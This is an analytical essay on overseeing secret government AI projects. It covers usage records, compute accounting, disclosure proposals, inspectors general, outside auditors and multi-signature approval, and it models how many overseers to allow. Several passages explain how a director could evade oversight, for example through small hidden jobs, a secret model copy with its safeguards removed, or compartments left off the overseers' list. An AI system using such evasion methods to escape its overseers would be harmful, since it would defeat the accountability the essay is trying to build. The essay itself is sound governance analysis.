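Records of how people use the AI are the hardest to share, because in an intelligence agency they may name a target. An agency could split each record in two. One part would list the user's office, the kind of data, the legal authority and who receives the results. The other would hold the targets' names. Many people could read the first part and notice, for example, that results were going to a campaign adviser. But a director can enter "suspected foreign contacts" for anyone, so somebody also has to check a sample of entries against the names.

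Figures on computing power mainly help detect large abuses. The system in the earlier example used 500 million tokens a day to sort a million messages. Reading 10,000 messages a day from politicians and their aides would take about 5 million, or 1% of that, which could easily be lost when the figures are rounded. An unannounced training run would be much harder to hide.

### Telling many people what the project is for

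Kokotajlo's proposed compromise for the AI Futures Project would guard the weights but open the leaders' decisions to public criticism. Some of the decisions he raises bear directly on misuse, such as which uses a project should allow and whether it should track who does what with the models. He also expects a project's security team to want to use AI to identify employees who might be leaking.

Kokotajlo and Dean Ball had earlier proposed a narrower plan in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). When a company first saw a major new capability, it would tell the public that the capability existed but not how it had achieved it. The government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Companies would also publish their model specs and their arguments that their models wouldn't cause a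 catastrophe, with sensitive passages removed.

Knowing what a model can do doesn't tell anyone what its owners are doing with it. Forethought would therefore also disclose who uses AI systems, for what and with how much computing power. Where publication is too dangerous, it wants at least four groups to know:

- a significant number of the project's employees
- officials in the executive branch
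- legislators, including several from each major party
- expert bodies such as independent auditors

The variety of people on this list matters as much as their number. A president may be able to dismiss executive officials and pressure employees, but has much less power over legislators from the opposing party.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a government AGI project, technical teams would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever the project scaled up its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by a set amount or a model showed a capability on an agreed list. The reports would go to a board, selected executive officials, an internal audit team and a team that estimates risks. Urgent reports could travel through something like CRITIC, a government system for emergency intelligence. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC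 cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

A director who used an existing model on politicians' messages wouldn't trigger either of the special reports, because the model would need no extra computing power and no new abilities. The quarterly report might not mention it either. Hastings-Woodhouse excludes the concentration of power from her study, so the reports she proposes mostly cover what models can do. A project could also require a report on new kinds of use, such as the first time a model receives domestic communications or sends results to a political office. Her plan already does part of this, since the board would have to approve each new model before staff used it internally, and could approve it for only some purposes.

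*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions for AI companies, including what tasks their internal models do, how long the models work without human direction, roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are, and which uses the company prohibits. It proposes that companies publish a summary and give regulators or trusted evaluators the details, at least every 90 days and sooner after a significant change. Laws in California and New York already require large developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

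These disclosures would still miss much of the misuse that matters here. The scheme proposed by Charnock and colleagues covers models that shape a company's own research or infrastructure, so it would exclude a model that reads intercepted messages for an agency. The four disclosures they rank as most urgent all concern the models' abilities and behavior or the safeguards around them. They give lower priority to disclosing who has access and which uses are prohibited, although this information would do more to expose a misuser. Reports are also hard to verify, and a director could conceal misuse with a truthful but vague description, such as "summarizing text."

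Security officials can object that openness helps rivals even when it reveals no techniques. News of a capability shows rivals that it is possible. Charnock and colleagues warn that rivals could also race harder if they see computing power shift toward internal research, and suggest publishing only rough or adjusted figures. Kokotajlo expects Chinese spies to learn most of the information anyway. He argues that project leaders tend to exaggerate how much openness helps rivals, and that an argument about safety doesn't help anyone build AI faster.

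His reply works less well for intelligence operations, where a careless remark might warn the target. People outside such an operation would need overseers to examine it on their behalf.

### Letting a few people look everywhere

Someone with access to every compartment can combine facts that employees can't. In the United States, an agency's inspector general is the obvious candidate, but the law limits what inspectors general can see. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* puts the Pentagon's inspector general under the control of the Secretary of Defense for any audit or investigation that requires access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The Secretary can forbid such an inquiry, and the inspector general must then report the prohibition.

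Other agencies have similar rules. The Secretary of Energy, whose department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and might host an AGI project, can deny the department's inspector general access to certain nuclear and intelligence information. According to a summary of the U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy*, the Secretary must explain the decision to the inspector general in writing within seven days, and the inspector general then has 30 days to notify Congress. Congress gave the Treasury Secretary a comparable power in 1988, according to *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities*. *Statement of Charles Bowsher, Comptroller General* describes a bill that would let the CIA's director stop an inquiry into current operations but require him to give the intelligence committees his reasons within a week.

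These rules let an agency head stop an inquiry and hide what it would have found, but he must notify the committees that he stopped it. The notice gives them a reason to ask questions, although an agency head protecting a lawful operation would send the same notice. The rules don't help if the inspector general doesn't know the compartment exists and so never asks to see it.

The few members of Congress who receive the details of a waived program may not know enough about AI to notice what has been left out, so Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive branch. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that ordinary inspectors general or the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, have the expertise either. She suggests a special inspector general for the project, like the ones who oversaw the reconstruction of Afghanistan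 and the bank bailout that began in 2008.

Outside auditors could supply technical skill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors see AI companies' decision logs, meeting notes and incident reports, interview staff, and check where the computing power went. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the third, they could detect most concealment, including a major training run that the company hadn't disclosed. Someone misusing AI would probably run small hidden jobs or a secret copy of a model with its safeguards removed, and auditors could expect to find these only at the fourth level. In January 2026 the researchers considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible.

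Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, test their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also told METR how their staff used and monitored AI. One outside group could therefore see confidential information from four rival companies, and the companies had no right to veto its public report.

Each company in METR's study could quit without any announcement at any time before it approved the use of its information, and a director with something to hide would have done so. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships affected which removals it challenged. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that wasn't central to its assessment. The study examined whether AI agents could operate without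 human permission, not whether executives were misusing them.

These overseers pose a security risk, because a person who can enter every compartment is an ideal recruit for a foreign spy service. But overseers need to know each compartment's purpose far more often than its techniques, and they can inspect records without taking them away. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on a company's premises, on monitored devices, or in the isolated "clean rooms" that firms use to examine each other's secrets before a merger. AI could summarize material too sensitive to show auditors.

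They also suggest having different auditors examine different parts of a company. This protects secrets, but as with other forms of compartmentalization, each auditor might find nothing wrong in their own part even if something is wrong overall. It works only if a lead auditor can see all the findings and go back to the underlying records.

### Requiring several people to act

Separation of duties lets insiders block an action by refusing to approve it. Knowledge alone doesn't give them that power. The CIA officers who disliked CHAOS, for example, could only write memos. Forethought recommends that different human teams control different stages of AI development, that several people review all the code, and that nobody can grant themselves access to a model that lacks safeguards. Projects that use more computing power would need more approvals.

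Requiring several approvals makes a misuser depend on more people, but compartments reduce how many of those people understand what they are approving. Suppose an action needs five signatures, and each signer who understands a misuse has a 30% chance of refusing. If all five understand, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If compartments leave each signer with only a 10% chance of understanding, each has a 3% chance of refusing for that reason, and the chance that at least one refuses falls to 14%. Even 20 such signers would block the action only 46% of the time, less often than two signers who always understood (51%).

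Dividing development among teams can create new compartments. One team might supply the training data and another the training code, and neither could see that the two together make the model loyal to the director. Letting each team read the others' work, but not change it, solves this. It would also let a spy on one team read more, so the project might give this access to only a few members of each team.

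Someone who signs off on using a model for a sensitive task mostly needs to know whose data the model will read, under what legal authority, and who will receive the results. None of this requires access to the weights or the methods. At least one signer should answer to someone other than the director. Legal opinions also need more than one informed reader, as the NSA's Stellar Wind program showed.

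Voting rules can also force a director to persuade people outside his own circle. Hastings-Woodhouse would let her board make minor, reversible decisions by simple majority but require a supermajority for the most consequential ones, such as deploying a new model inside the project. She suggests appointing members as the government does for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three of them from the same party. On a full board, three members of one party could win a simple-majority vote alone, but they would need at least one member from outside the party if a supermajority meant four votes. But Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board to technical safety as far as possible, so it would need a wider mandate to rule on whose messages a model may read.

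Security officials may object that extra signatures slow down urgent work and that a signer could obstruct a legitimate operation. Hastings-Woodhouse, who proposes letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run, addresses a similar danger by requiring senior approval for any halt longer than about an hour. An urgent operation could likewise begin with one signature and stop automatically unless a second signer approved it within a day. Security managers already use two-person rules against spies and thieves, so the disagreement is usually over how much to tell the second person.

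### How many overseers are worth the risk?

Suppose ten overseers can see everything in a secret project, and each has an independent 30% chance of objecting to a given misuse. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking the project's secrets in any year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%.

| Overseers | Chance that at least one objects | Chance of a leak in a year |
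|---|---|---|
| 5, chosen independently | 83% | 2.5% |
| 10, chosen independently | 97% | 4.9% |
| 20, chosen independently | 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 10, all chosen by the director, who object with probability 0.03 | 26% | 4.9% |
| 7 loyalists who never object and 3 chosen independently | 66% | 4.9% |

Going from five overseers to ten adds 14 percentage points to the chance of an objection and about 2.4 to the chance of a leak. Going from ten to twenty adds less than three points to the chance of an objection and almost five to the chance of a leak. On these numbers, a project should have about ten overseers unless a leak would do very little harm.

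Over ten years, ten overseers would have a 39% chance of leaking something, even if the director never misused the project. This assumes that each overseer has a 0.5% chance of leaking each year, which is an invented figure about 20 times the highest rate Grimes estimated. At his rate, the yearly risk from ten overseers would be about 0.2%, but the true figure could be well above that because his cases involved people exposing scandals rather than selling secrets.

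If the project also had 500 employees, each with the same 0.5% chance of leaking in a year, the yearly risk of at least one leak would already be 91.8%, and adding ten overseers would raise it only to 92.2%. This comparison understates the risk from overseers, because an employee in a narrow compartment can leak only a fragment of the design, while an overseer may be able to leak all of it. Denying overseers access to weights and techniques would limit the damage more than cutting their number from ten to eight.

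If the director chooses all ten overseers, he can pick people who almost never object. If each has a 0.03 probability of objecting, the chance that at least one objects falls from 97% to 26%, but the leak risk stays the same. Reaching 97% again would take about 117 such overseers, and a group that large would have a 44% chance of a leak each year. Three independently chosen members would protect the project better than all ten of the director's choices, even if the other seven never objected to anything.

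If the director controls what the overseers see, he can avoid objections without choosing who they are. Leaving one compartment off their list would hide it from all ten, so none of them could object to it, however independent they were. Checking the project's total computing power and spending against its list of compartments could reveal a large omission, but probably not a small one.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, supports the worry about who picks the overseers. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants and had independent technicians repeat some of the measurements. Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit.

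The researchers changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of the plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had technicians recheck a fifth of their readings. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. Auditors became 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. A director's influence could therefore distort oversight even if he appointed honest people, as long as they depended on him for their next assignment.

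Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging whether an intelligence operation is lawful. Still, a secret project could copy the main features. Congressional leaders from both parties could assemble a pool of people with clearances, draw overseers from it at random, pay them from a separate budget and have a second team repeat some of their reviews. The second team would need the same access as the first. If it also had ten members, the yearly chance of a leak would rise from 5% to nearly 10%.
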